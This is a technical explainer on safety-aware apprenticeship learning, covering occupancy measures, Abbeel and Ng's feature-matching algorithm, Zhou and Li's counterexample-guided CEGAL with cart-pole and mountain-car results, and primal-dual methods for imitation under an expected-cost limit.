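# Safety-aware apprenticeship learning: imitating an expert under a limit on expected cost, and what the choice of distance changes

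## Imitating an expert, and what an expected-cost limit adds

Apprenticeship learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The agent receives no score from the task itself and has to learn to perform about as well as the expert. In safety-aware apprenticeship learning, a designer also assigns a cost to undesirable events, such as collisions or time spent in a restricted area, and limits the total cost the agent may incur on average. The agent should imitate the expert as closely as this limit allows.

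People usually turn to an expert because they find it hard to write down what they want. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians and many other things. Although both researchers could drive, neither believed he could put numbers on that trade-off. Engineers who do try tend to adjust the numbers by hand until the behaviour looks right.

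The most direct way to use a recording is behavioural cloning, in which the learner copies each of the expert's choices, such as braking where the expert braked. It tends to need a lot of data, as Ho and Ermon (2016) note in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, because its errors compound. A small mistake takes the learner somewhere the expert never went, where the recordings offer no guidance, and the next mistake is larger. The methods below compare whole courses of behaviour instead of single choices, so they need a way to write a course of behaviour down.

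### States, policies and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly under uncertainty. It has a finite set of states s, a finite set of actions a, a distribution ρ over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward r(s,a) for each state-action pair and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its undiscounted value. Apprenticeship learning uses the same model, but the agent cannot see the reward.

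A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. A demonstration records the states visited in one run of the expert's policy and, in most of the later work, the actions taken.

Action probabilities are a poor basis for comparing two policies, since a large difference in a state that neither of them visits makes no difference at all. The occupancy measure fixes this. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the relative frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair, discounted by how far in the future the visit lies:

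λ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1−γ makes the entries add up to one, so λ is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon, among others, leave the factor out, so their occupancies are expected discounted visit counts. The choice makes no substantive difference, but it explains why formulas in this literature differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ).

Suppose a robot starts in a hall. It can wait, which keeps it in the hall, or go, which takes it to a loading dock where it stays for good. Let γ be 0.9, and let the robot go with probability one half at every step in the hall. Its occupancy measure is then 1/11 for waiting in the hall, 1/11 for going, and 9/11 for staying at the dock.

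Not every list of numbers that adds up to one is an occupancy measure. The robot cannot spend 90% of its discounted time at the dock and none of it getting there. What singles out the possible lists is a bookkeeping condition, one equation per state, which goes by the name of the Bellman flow constraints:

Σₐ λ(s,a) = (1−γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) λ(s′,a′)

The left side is the share of time the policy spends in s. The right side is the share that begins in s plus the share that flows in from all pairs (s′,a′). For the hall, the equation is 2/11 = 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/11, which holds.

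Let Λ be the set of vectors λ that satisfy these equations and have nonnegative entries summing to one. Because Λ is bounded and the equations are linear and finite in number, it is a convex polytope, which is a solid with flat faces, possibly in many dimensions, that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

So every policy gives a point in Λ. The converse also holds, and it is what makes the construction useful. Given any λ in Λ, divide each entry by the total for its state:

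π(a|s) = λ(s,a) / Σₐ′ λ(s,a′)

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that this π has λ as its occupancy measure. Substituting π into the flow constraints gives a linear system that both λ and π's own occupancy measure solve. Because γ is below 1, that system has at most one solution, so the two are equal. The formula for π is undefined only in states where λ is zero for every action, since it would divide zero by zero, but any choice of actions there leaves the occupancy measure unchanged.

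Suppose the robot flips a coin once, at the start, and then either always goes or always waits. The occupancy measure of this mixture is the average of the two policies' measures: 0.5 on waiting, 0.05 on going and 0.45 at the dock. Reading a policy back from it by division gives one that goes with probability 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven, rather than one in two. Syed and colleagues show that for every coin-flip mixture there is a single policy, depending only on the current state, that earns the same expected return.

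### Why expected cost is linear

Now let c(s,a) be a cost for each state-action pair. Each visit to a pair adds the same cost however the agent came to be there, so the expected total depends only on how often the visits occur:

expected discounted cost = 1/(1−γ) · Σ c(s,a) λ(s,a)

Expected cost is a weighted sum of the entries of the occupancy measure λ, so it is linear in λ. It is not linear in the policy's action probabilities. Suppose each step in the robot's hall costs 1. A robot that leaves at once has an expected cost of 1, and one that never leaves has an expected cost of 10. A robot that flips a coin once to choose between these two policies has an expected cost of 5.5, halfway between them. But a robot that leaves with probability one half at each step has an expected cost of only about 1.8, even though its action probabilities are halfway between those of the first two robots.

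An upper bound on expected cost, or expected-cost limit, is then one more linear inequality. It keeps only the part of Λ on one side of a hyperplane, which is also a convex polytope unless it is empty. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with an objective and one or more such limits. When the objective is ordinary reward, the problem is a linear program over Λ, and reliable solvers for linear programs have existed for decades. However, λ has one entry for every state-action pair, and realistic tasks have far too many pairs for this to be practical.

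### Three ways to measure the gap

Write λ for the learner's occupancy measure and λ_e for the expert's. To ask for behaviour close to the expert's is to ask for a small gap between the two, and at least three measures of the gap are in common use. Squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences:

‖λ − λ_e‖² = Σ (λ(s,a) − λ_e(s,a))²

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares ratios instead of differences. It depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not a distance in the strict sense, and it gives two measures. Forward KL averages the log-ratio over what the expert does:

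D(λ_e ‖ λ) = Σ λ_e(s,a) log( λ_e(s,a) / λ(s,a) )

Reverse KL averages it over what the learner does:

D(λ ‖ λ_e) = Σ λ(s,a) log( λ(s,a) / λ_e(s,a) )

A term with zero weight counts as zero, while a term with positive weight and a zero denominator makes the sum infinite. Forward KL is therefore infinite if the learner never does something that the expert does, and reverse KL is infinite if the learner does anything that the expert never does. If an expert robot goes with probability one half and the learner always goes at once, their squared Euclidean distance is about 0.015 and the reverse KL is about 0.095, but the forward KL is infinite because the expert sometimes waits and the learner never does.

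All three are zero exactly when the learner matches the expert, and all three are convex in λ. The choice among them does not affect the answer when a perfect match is possible, but it can when the cost limit rules one out.

### The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng

In the early work, Abbeel and Ng compared a summary of the occupancy measures rather than the full measures, because the summary gives a guarantee about reward.

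Apprenticeship learning assumes that the designer can name the features the reward depends on, even if nobody can say how much each one matters. The features are k numbers between 0 and 1 that describe each state, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the right-hand lane. If φ(s) is the list of features of state s, the true reward is v · φ(s) for some unknown list of weights v whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The expert may be trying to maximise this reward, but the method does not need the expert to succeed.

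The feature expectations of a policy are the features it accumulates on average, with discounting:

Φ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

A policy's feature expectations, Φ(π), are linear in its occupancy measure, as is its expected cost. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights v, the policy's expected return is v · Φ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return, whatever v is. The expert's feature expectations, Φ_E, are computed from the demonstrations by summing the discounted features along each run and averaging over the runs.

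The algorithm builds up a list of policies as follows.

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector w, of Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin. The margin t is the expert's lead over the best of them.
3. If t is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise treat w · φ(s) as if it were the reward, and compute an optimal policy for it with any standard reinforcement learning method.
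5. Compute the feature expectations of the new policy, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

Step 2 finds the flat boundary that best separates the expert's point from a set of other points, which is the problem a support vector machine (a standard classification method) solves. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the loop as one component producing a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy found so far, and another searching for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a line of vector arithmetic and converged slightly faster in their tests.

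At the end, the designer has a list of policies and can either inspect them and pick one, or solve a small optimisation problem to find the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. The agent carries out the mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start of each run and following it throughout.

### Why matching features protects the reward

Take a single policy π and let d = Φ_E − Φ(π) be the gap between its feature expectations and the expert's. Under weights w the expert leads by w · d. Which w of length at most 1 makes this lead largest? The inner product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the best w has full length and points in the same direction as d. That gives

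max w · d = ‖d‖, where the maximum runs over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1

For example, if the gap is (0.3, −0.4), the worst weights are (0.6, −0.8) and the lead is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5, which is the length of the gap. Ho and Ermon state the same identity in terms of costs. Finding the reward that most favours the expert therefore also measures Euclidean distance. With several policies on the list, the margin t is the distance from the expert's point to the nearest mixture of those policies, so a small t justifies stopping.

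The true weights v are somewhere among the candidates, since a vector whose absolute values add up to at most 1 also has length at most 1. Whatever v turns out to be, it cannot do more damage than the worst candidate:

|v · Φ_E − v · Φ(π)| ≤ ‖Φ_E − Φ(π)‖ ≤ ε

The learner's return is within ε of the expert's under the unknown reward, and the algorithm need not identify that reward. Its final weights give a direction that separated the expert from some earlier policies, and they may be very different from v.

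Abbeel and Ng bound the number of rounds by a quantity that grows slightly faster than k, the number of features, and they show that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1−δ. The second bound is very cautious. For 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, it requires about 19,000 demonstrations. In their driving simulator, which also had 15 features, they used one two-minute demonstration. On a 128 by 128 grid, their learner needed only a few demonstrations to come close to the expert's return, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more.

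The driving results also show that the guarantee does not make the learner safe when the expert is unsafe. One of the researchers drove in five styles. In the "nice" style, the demonstration had a collision score of 0.0000 and the learned policy 0.0001. In the "nasty" style, where the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the scores were 0.1167 and 0.1332, and the method was still working as intended. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that the inequality above holds in both directions, so the apprentice can do neither much worse nor much better than the expert. Their own algorithm removes the upper bound by having the designer specify in advance which features are good or bad, and it can then beat a poor expert. But it still measures the learner against the expert's record, so a designer cannot set a fixed limit on collisions.

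### From safe demonstrations to an explicit limit

Imitating a safe expert keeps the learner's expected cost within ε of the expert's if the cost is itself a weighted sum of the features, with a weight vector of length at most 1. The argument of the last section then applies to cost as well as reward, but the guarantee depends on conditions that may not hold.

If a hazardous state has the same features as a safe one, a learner can match the expert's feature expectations exactly while spending its time in the hazardous state. The demonstrations may also be unrepresentative. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, observe that human experts mostly demonstrate success, since demonstrating failure can mean wrecking a vehicle. An estimate of Φ_E from successful runs alone leaves out the expert's failures, so the learner has no negative examples from which to infer that a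 hazard exists. In their grid world, the learner trained on 10,000 demonstrations with no unsafe steps had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell, compared with 24.6% for the expert policy.

The expert may also not be safe enough. The limit on expected cost can be stricter than the expert's behavior from the start, or someone can tighten it after the learning is over. In either case, imitating the expert more closely makes the learner more likely to exceed the limit.

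The remedy is to state the limit separately from the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng came close to this in their closing remarks. They note that a linear program over visitation rates would allow direct constraints on the learned policy's behaviour, but could be solved exactly only for small problems. Four years later, Syed and colleagues wrote apprenticeship learning as such a program, without a cost limit. On a 128-by-128 grid, it came within 5% of the expert's return in 80 seconds, compared with 308 seconds for the fastest of their iterative methods.

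Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the version with a limit. Among all the behaviours that are possible in the environment and whose expected cost respects the limit, find the one closest to the expert's. With b for the limit:

minimise dist(λ, λ_e) over λ in Λ, subject to 1/(1−γ) · Σ c(s,a) λ(s,a) ≤ b

Ying and colleagues write the limit as zero, which is equivalent after subtracting (1−γ)b from the cost of every step. They allow "dist" to be any distance between occupancy measures and give the Euclidean distance and KL divergence as examples, without specifying the direction of the KL divergence. The objective is no longer linear, but the problem stays convex with any of the three measures defined above, and the methods for solving it rely on that convexity.

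If the designer knows λ_e exactly and the expert respects the limit, the solution is λ_e itself, at distance zero, and the limit has no effect. The limit matters when the expert exceeds it, or when the learner has only an estimate or a partial summary of the expert's behavior.

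## Checking learned policies with a model checker: grid world, cart-pole and mountain car

Zhou and Li, who named safety-aware apprenticeship learning, introduced it with the 8-by-8 grid world from the last section. An agent starts in the upper-left corner and tries to reach the lower-right. At each step it chooses to stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, but with 20% probability it moves at random instead. Some cells are unsafe, and the measure of safety is the probability that the agent enters any of them within 64 steps.

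The probability of reaching an unsafe state is 24.6% for the expert's policy, which is optimal for the true reward, and 82.6% for the policy learned from 10,000 accident-free demonstrations. Zhou and Li's method finds a policy at 19.0% when the limit is 20% and one at 4.2% when the limit is 5%, and both limits are below the expert's probability.

### How accident-free demonstrations produce an unsafe policy

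If a policy enters an unsafe cell in about a quarter of its runs, the chance that it avoids unsafe cells in a hundred runs in a row is less than one in a trillion. The 10,000 demonstrations are therefore a selection of the expert's good runs.

A learner that imitates only safe runs can still be unsafe. The algorithm summarizes the runs in four features, each of which depends on the distance to one of the four cells with the highest or lowest rewards. It then searches for a reward that explains why the expert does better than other policies, and a reward for reaching the goal explains most of that. The learned reward map is high only around the goal and hardly distinguishes the unsafe cells from their neighbours, so an optimal policy for that map can pass through them.

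The stopping rule can also accept a learner that enters unsafe cells. Zhou and Li's experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 and stopped when the learner's feature expectations were within ε = 10 of the expert's. Since each feature lies between 0 and 1, spending one step in an unsafe cell instead of a safe one changes each of the four feature expectations by at most 1, and so moves the whole vector a distance of at most 2. A learner could spend four steps of every run in unsafe cells, match the expert for the rest of the run, and still be within 8 of the expert's feature expectations.

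### The safety formula

Zhou and Li write the limit in Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about how likely a random system is to do something. With p* for the limit and T for the number of steps, the formula is

P≤p* [ true U≤T unsafe ]

U stands for "until". A run satisfies the part in brackets if it reaches an unsafe state within T steps and "true" holds at every step before that. Since "true" always holds, the formula requires the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps to be at most p*.

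A model checker is a program that takes a model and a formula and works out whether the formula holds. Once the policy is fixed, the agent has no choices left to make, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with known probabilities. Let xⱼ(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within j steps from s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise x₀(s) is 0, and for longer horizons

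xⱼ(s) = Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) xⱼ₋₁(s′)

In the grid world, 64 rounds of this calculation give the probability exactly, without simulating any runs. Zhou and Li used an existing model checker, PRISM, for this step.

### Counterexamples

When a policy breaks the limit p*, the learning algorithm needs a counterexample as well as the probability of reaching an unsafe state. A counterexample is a set of paths, each ending at its first unsafe state, whose probabilities add up to more than p*.

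The robot from the last section leaves the hall with probability 0.5 at each step. In this example the loading dock is off limits, and the chance of reaching it within three steps must not exceed 0.6. The robot can get there by going at once (probability 0.5), waiting once first (0.25) or waiting twice first (0.125), for a total of 0.875. The most likely path is not enough to prove that the robot breaks the limit, but the two most likely paths have a combined probability of 0.75. They form a minimal counterexample, meaning one with as few paths as possible.

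To find such a set in a larger model, a program can treat the Markov chain as a graph in which more likely steps are shorter, and list the shortest paths to an unsafe state until their total probability passes p*. Zhou and Li generated theirs with a tool called COMICS. A high limit can make the list very long, so they suggest using a lower limit for this calculation, which keeps only the most likely paths.

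A counterexample, like the demonstrations, is a set of runs, so it has feature expectations and the learner can use it as a negative example. Other researchers had already used recordings of failed attempts this way, but Zhou and Li object that the earlier method needs many failures and can be very expensive. A model checker derives its failures from the model, so no real crashes are needed.

### The CEGAL loop

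Zhou and Li call their algorithm Counterexample-Guided Apprenticeship Learning (CEGAL). It keeps a list of policies that meet the limit and a list of counterexamples from policies that do not. It also uses a weight k between 0 and 1, which has nothing to do with the number of features, also written k in the last section. Write Φ_C for the feature expectations of a counterexample C. In each round, the learner chooses the weight vector w, of length at most 1, that makes the smallest value of this expression as large as possible:

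w · [ k(Φ_E − Φ(π)) + (1−k)(Φ(π̃) − Φ_C) ]

π and π̃ can be any policies on the safe list, and C can be any counterexample. The term multiplied by k is the expert's margin over the learner's policies, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The term multiplied by 1−k is the safe policies' margin over the counterexamples. When k is 1, the method is ordinary apprenticeship learning, and lowering k gives more weight to avoiding the counterexamples.

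The loop runs as follows.

1. Put a policy that already meets the limit on the safe list. Set k to 1 and its floor to 0. Learn a first candidate from the demonstrations by ordinary apprenticeship learning.
2. Have the verifier, which is the model checker, compute the candidate's probability of reaching an unsafe state.
3. If the candidate meets the limit and is within ε of the expert, return it and stop. If it meets the limit but is further away, add it to the safe list, raise the floor to the current k, and set k back to 1.
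4. If the candidate breaks the limit, add a counterexample to the other list. If k is within a small tolerance σ of the floor, return the safe policy closest to the expert and stop. Otherwise, lower k part of the way towards the floor.
5. Find w, compute an optimal policy for the reward w · φ(s), and return to step 2 with that policy as the candidate.

The learner thus shifts towards avoidance after each failure and tries again for closer imitation after each success. In the experiments, each failure moved k halfway to its floor and σ was 0.00001, so 18 unsafe candidates in a row are enough to end the search.

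Zhou and Li prove that the loop terminates, because each safe candidate that does not end the search raises the floor by at least a fixed amount. With their settings, that amount is so small that the proof allows for 200,000 increases, but they capped the experiments at 50 rounds.

The learner can act on a counterexample only through the features. If an unsafe state has the same features as a safe one, the verifier will still detect the problem, but no choice of w can penalise the unsafe state without also penalising the safe one.

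### What Theorem 1 guarantees

By Theorem 1, if the starting policy meets the limit, the policy that CEGAL returns does too, and its feature expectations are no further from the expert's than those of the starting policy.

CEGAL returns either a candidate that has just passed the check or a member of the safe list, so the result always meets the limit. It is also at least as close to the expert as the starting policy. If the result comes from the list, it is the closest policy there, and the list includes the starting policy. If it is a candidate within ε of the expert, the starting policy must have been further away than ε, or the algorithm would have stopped before the first round.

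This is a strong guarantee of safety, as far as the model is accurate, but a weak guarantee of imitation, because the starting policy may be almost useless. In the grid world, for example, a policy of never leaving the first cell is a valid start. A designer with no obvious starting policy can compute the safest possible one with the tool PRISM-games. If even that policy breaks the limit, no policy can meet it.

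In the worst case, CEGAL returns the starting policy. Zhou and Li point out that this may happen because no policy both meets the limit and comes within ε of the expert. But the theorem doesn't rule out that the search missed a much better safe policy.

### Cart-pole and mountain car

Zhou and Li also tested CEGAL on two standard control problems from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it for up to 200 steps. They called a state unsafe if the pole leaned at least 20 degrees to one side while the cart was at least 0.3 units from the centre on the same side. The learner had 2,000 demonstrations, all of which kept the pole up for 200 steps without reaching an unsafe state.

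| Cart-pole policy | Probability of an unsafe state | Average steps upright | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning, no limit | 49.1% | 165 | 2 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 | – |
| CEGAL, limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 10 |
| CEGAL, limit 25% | 9.3% | 136 | 14 |
| CEGAL, limit 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 10 |
| CEGAL, limit 15% | 6.9% | 118 | 22 |
| CEGAL, limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 | 22 |
| CEGAL, limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 | 50 |

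The safest policy lets the pole fall straight away, before the cart has moved far enough to count as unsafe. All the CEGAL policies meet their limits. Zhou and Li describe the performance of the policies with limits from 30% to 10% as comparable to that of ordinary apprenticeship learning, although these policies keep the pole up for 18% to 28% fewer steps. At 5%, the pole stays up for about half as long.

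In mountain car, a car in a valley must build momentum by rocking back and forth to reach the top on the right within 66 steps. The safety rule is a speed limit near both edges. All 2,000 demonstrations stayed within this limit, and they took 40 steps on average.

| Mountain-car policy | Probability of speeding | Average steps to the top | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning, no limit | 69.2% | 54 | 50 |
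| Safest policy | 0.0% | Fails | – |
| CEGAL, limit 60% | 43.4% | 57 | 9 |
| CEGAL, limit 50% | 47.2% | 55 | 17 |
| CEGAL, limit 40% | 29.3% | 61 | 26 |
| CEGAL, limit 30% | 18.9% | 64 | 17 |
| CEGAL, limit 20% | 4.9% | Fails | 40 |

At a limit of 20%, the car never reaches the top in time. Zhou and Li say the drop at the tightest cart-pole limit occurs because a tighter safety condition leaves the agent less room to manoeuvre. That cannot fully explain the loss in either task, since the demonstrations were both safe and successful. Some of the loss must come from the method, whether the features, the model, the cap on rounds or the search.

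The cart-pole table shows that CEGAL's search can miss better policies. The policy it found under the 10% limit also meets the 30% limit, and is both safer and better at balancing than the one it found under the 30% limit. Choosing randomly between policies for each run would do better still, but Zhou and Li considered only deterministic policies. An agent that used the unconstrained policy for 54% of its runs and the 10% policy for the rest would have an unsafe probability of just under 30% and keep the pole up for about 152 steps, compared with CEGAL's 121.

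Even so, the counterexamples clearly help. Under a 10% limit, CEGAL keeps the pole up for 136 steps, while mixing the unconstrained policy with the safest one, which requires no counterexamples, would keep it up for only about 40.

The safety figures have a more serious problem. The true dynamics of the two Gym tasks were unknown to the learner, so Zhou and Li built a finite MDP for each from sampled data. In cart-pole, the unsafe probabilities come from checking this model, while the average steps come from 5,000 runs in the simulator. The table does not report how many simulator runs were unsafe. If the model misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step, its reach probability over 200 steps can be wrong by up to 18 percentage points. Theorem 1 does not account for this difference between the model and the simulator.

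### Running times and later versions

Computation time grows quickly with the number of states. On a four-core desktop processor, the main steps of Zhou and Li's method took about 1.4 seconds per round for the 64-cell grid, nearly all of it in PRISM. They took 3.3 seconds with 1,024 cells and 57 seconds with 4,096 cells, including 26 seconds for computing feature expectations and 23 seconds for model checking.

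*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022), a master's project, extended CEGAL to two agents on the same grid. With a limit of 25% for each agent, their unsafe probabilities fell from 92% and 87% to 34% and 26%. Both are still above the limit, which should be impossible for policies that passed the check. Zhao gives the figures for "the entire learning process", so they may include candidate policies that failed.

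A joint model has one state for each pair of positions, so two agents on a 16-by-16 grid need 65,536 states. One round at that size took Zhao about an hour and three quarters, and the settings allowed up to 200 rounds. The agents did not interact, so checking each one separately in a 256-state model would have been enough. Separate checks would not work for agents that can collide with each other.

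Counterexamples can also go back to the person giving the demonstrations. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, had a person steer a simulated agent, cloned a strategy from the recordings and checked the resulting Markov chain. If the strategy failed, they showed the person counterexamples so that he or she could improve on it. This suits tasks in which people can recognise and correct mistakes.

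### A reach probability is an expected cost

A limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state is a special case of a limit on expected cost if the state records whether the agent has already been somewhere unsafe.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, prove this for tasks that end at the first unsafe state. They add an extra state to which the agent moves after the task has ended. Moving there from an unsafe state costs 1, and everything else is free. The total cost of a run is therefore 1 if the run is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, so

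expected total cost = 1 · Pr(unsafe) + 0 · Pr(safe) = Pr(unsafe)

In Zhou and Li's grid world, a run continues after entering an unsafe cell. To count only the first such visit, we can add a flag to the state, as Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) note in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. The flag starts at 0 and changes to 1 after the first visit to an unsafe cell. That visit has cost 1, and later visits have cost 0. The state also needs a step counter to enforce the 64-step deadline. The PCTL formula is then an ordinary expected-cost limit with b = p*.

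It matters that the agent incurs the cost only once per run. Suppose that a tenth of all runs enter the unsafe area and stay there for five steps. The probability of an unsafe run is 0.1, but if every unsafe step cost 1, the expected cost would be 0.5. Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to p* therefore keeps the probability of an unsafe run within p*, but is often too strict. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most researchers avoid solving the probability version directly, and describes a conservative approximation that likewise sums over steps. A larger limit can be too lenient. For instance, an average of one unsafe step per run allows every run to be unsafe. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats limits on cumulative cost as more lenient than limits on probability.

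Geibel and Wysotzki's result also depends on leaving out the discount. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 64 is discounted to 0.53, so a discounted limit of 20% could allow a policy that is unsafe in 38% of runs. The step counter makes it possible to correct for this by setting the cost of a first unsafe visit at step j to γ⁻ʲ instead of 1. The discount then cancels, and the expected discounted cost is exactly the reach probability.

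The conversion makes the model larger. A flag and a counter running from 0 to 64 turn the grid's 64 states into 8,320. Some PCTL requirements, such as staying with high probability in states from which an accident is unlikely, need more than a single flag. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) handles these nested requirements by adding the probabilities to the state and restricting how the agent may randomise over its actions. The agent meets the requirements both during and after training, but it learns from a known reward instead of an expert.

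Because only the first unsafe visit adds to the cost, the limit gives the agent no reason to be careful afterward. Schmid and colleagues describe a related problem in ordinary control tasks, where a policy may deliberately fail on some runs because failing adds little cost. In their simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with a probability of 60%. The standard policy sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy and took a long, safe route the rest of the time. When they counted only the energy used on safe runs, the average energy used per successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

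## Imitation as a convex problem with a cost limit

Zhou and Li's search could return one policy when a safer and better one existed. Ying and colleagues avoid this in principle by looking for the policy closest to the expert that stays within a limit on expected cost. This problem is convex when written in terms of occupancy measures, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

Ying, Guo and colleagues published the formulation in 2022 and revised the paper in May 2024 under a new title, *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction*. The revision keeps the problem and the convergence rates for a learner with exact information. It adds new experiments and an algorithm that learns from sampled runs.

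Both versions credit the safety-aware problem to Zhou and Li and describe it as a limit on expected total cost. Zhou and Li bounded the probability of reaching an unsafe state, but the flag and step counter from the last section turn that probability into an expected cost. Ying and colleagues also compare full occupancy measures instead of feature expectations, and they minimize the distance instead of accepting any policy within ε.

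### Absorbing the limit into the cost

The problem is to minimise dist(λ, λ_e) over λ in Λ, subject to

Σ c(s,a) λ(s,a) ≤ 0

As in the first section, subtracting (1−γ)b from every cost changes the designer's limit from b to zero. This works for any policy because the entries of λ add up to one.

In the example of the robot that waits in a hall or goes to a loading dock, γ = 0.9 and each step in the hall has a cost of 1. For a limit of 1.5, we subtract 0.15 from the cost of every step, so a step in the hall now costs 0.85 and a step at the dock costs −0.15. The expert, who leaves with probability one half at each step, spends 2/11 of its discounted time in the hall. Its adjusted cost is 0.85 × 2/11 − 0.15 × 9/11, or about 0.032. This is above zero, so the expert breaks the limit, which agrees with its original expected cost of 1.82 being above 1.5. From here on, c is the adjusted cost.

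### Convex in λ but not in the policy's parameters

A standard convex solver can solve this problem directly when the model is small and the transition probabilities are known. For larger tasks, designers instead use a policy with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Ying and colleagues use a softmax policy, which gives each action a score that depends on θ and chooses the action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

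Changing the variables from λ to θ destroys the convexity of both the objective and the constraint. Suppose an agent reaches a hazard only by turning left at one junction and then right at the next. A policy that always turns left is safe, and so is one that always turns right. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that reaches the hazard in a quarter of its runs, whereas averaging their occupancy measures gives one that never reaches it.

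The objective has the same problem in the robot example. If the expert waits forever, the squared Euclidean distance is 0 for a learner that never leaves and 1.82 for one that leaves at once. If the distance were convex in the probability of leaving, it would be at most 0.91 for a learner that leaves with probability one half, but it is 1.50. This is because nearly all the change in behaviour happens at small probabilities of leaving.

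This difficulty also arises with ordinary rewards. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) studies that case, where the lack of convexity makes it hard to prove that simultaneous updates of the policy and a cost penalty converge.

### Pseudo-rewards and the price of cost

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a price μ ≥ 0 per unit of cost:

L(λ, μ) = −dist(λ, λ_e) − μ Σ c(s,a) λ(s,a)

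The learner chooses λ to make L large, while the algorithm adjusts μ to make it small. If the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, raising μ lowers L without bound. If the expected cost is below the limit, L is lowest at μ = 0. The largest L that the learner can guarantee for every μ is therefore minus the smallest distance that the limit allows.

How can a reinforcement learning method, which expects a reward for each step, improve a distance between two whole courses of behaviour? Suppose that a small change in the policy changes λ(s,a) by Δ(s,a). To first order, L changes by the sum of Δ(s,a) times the derivative of L with respect to λ(s,a). An ordinary return would change by the same amount if those derivatives were the rewards. So for one small step the learner can use

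−∂dist/∂λ(s,a) − μ c(s,a)

as its reward. The first term is the pseudo-reward, and the second charges for cost at the current price. Ying and colleagues call the whole expression the shadow reward.

The table gives the pseudo-reward for each distance, with values for an expert robot that leaves with probability 1/2 and a learner that leaves with probability 1/11.

| Distance | Pseudo-reward | Waiting | Going | At the dock |
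|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | 2(λ_e − λ) | −0.82 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Reverse KL | log(λ_e/λ) − 1 | −2.70 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Forward KL | λ_e/λ | 0.18 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

All three pseudo-rewards favour leaving sooner. Some are negative everywhere, but this does not matter because adding a constant to the reward of every pair doesn't change the ranking of policies. The −1 in the reverse KL formula has no effect for the same reason.

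The formulas differ most at the extremes. The squared Euclidean pseudo-reward always lies between −2 and 2. Under reverse KL, an action the expert never takes has a pseudo-reward of minus infinity. Under forward KL, the pseudo-reward for an action the expert takes grows without limit as the learner's frequency of taking it approaches zero. These differences can lead to different policies, as the examples in the next section show.

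A pseudo-reward is valid only near the current policy. If the robot fully optimised the squared Euclidean pseudo-reward in the table, it would leave the hall at once and wait less than the expert does. The pseudo-reward recomputed for that policy would favour waiting, and fully optimising it would keep the robot in the hall forever. The learner therefore has to take small steps and recompute the pseudo-reward after each one.

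### The primal-dual loop

The algorithm alternates between the policy and the price. Ying and colleagues call it the primal-dual policy gradient method.

1. Compute the current policy's occupancy measure and adjusted cost.
2. Compute the pseudo-reward and subtract μ times the cost.
3. Change θ by a small gradient step that increases the return under this reward.
4. Add η times the adjusted cost to μ, where η is the step size for the price. If μ falls below zero, set it to zero, and if it rises above a fixed cap, set it to the cap.

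With several limits, each has its own price, and step 4 updates each one separately.

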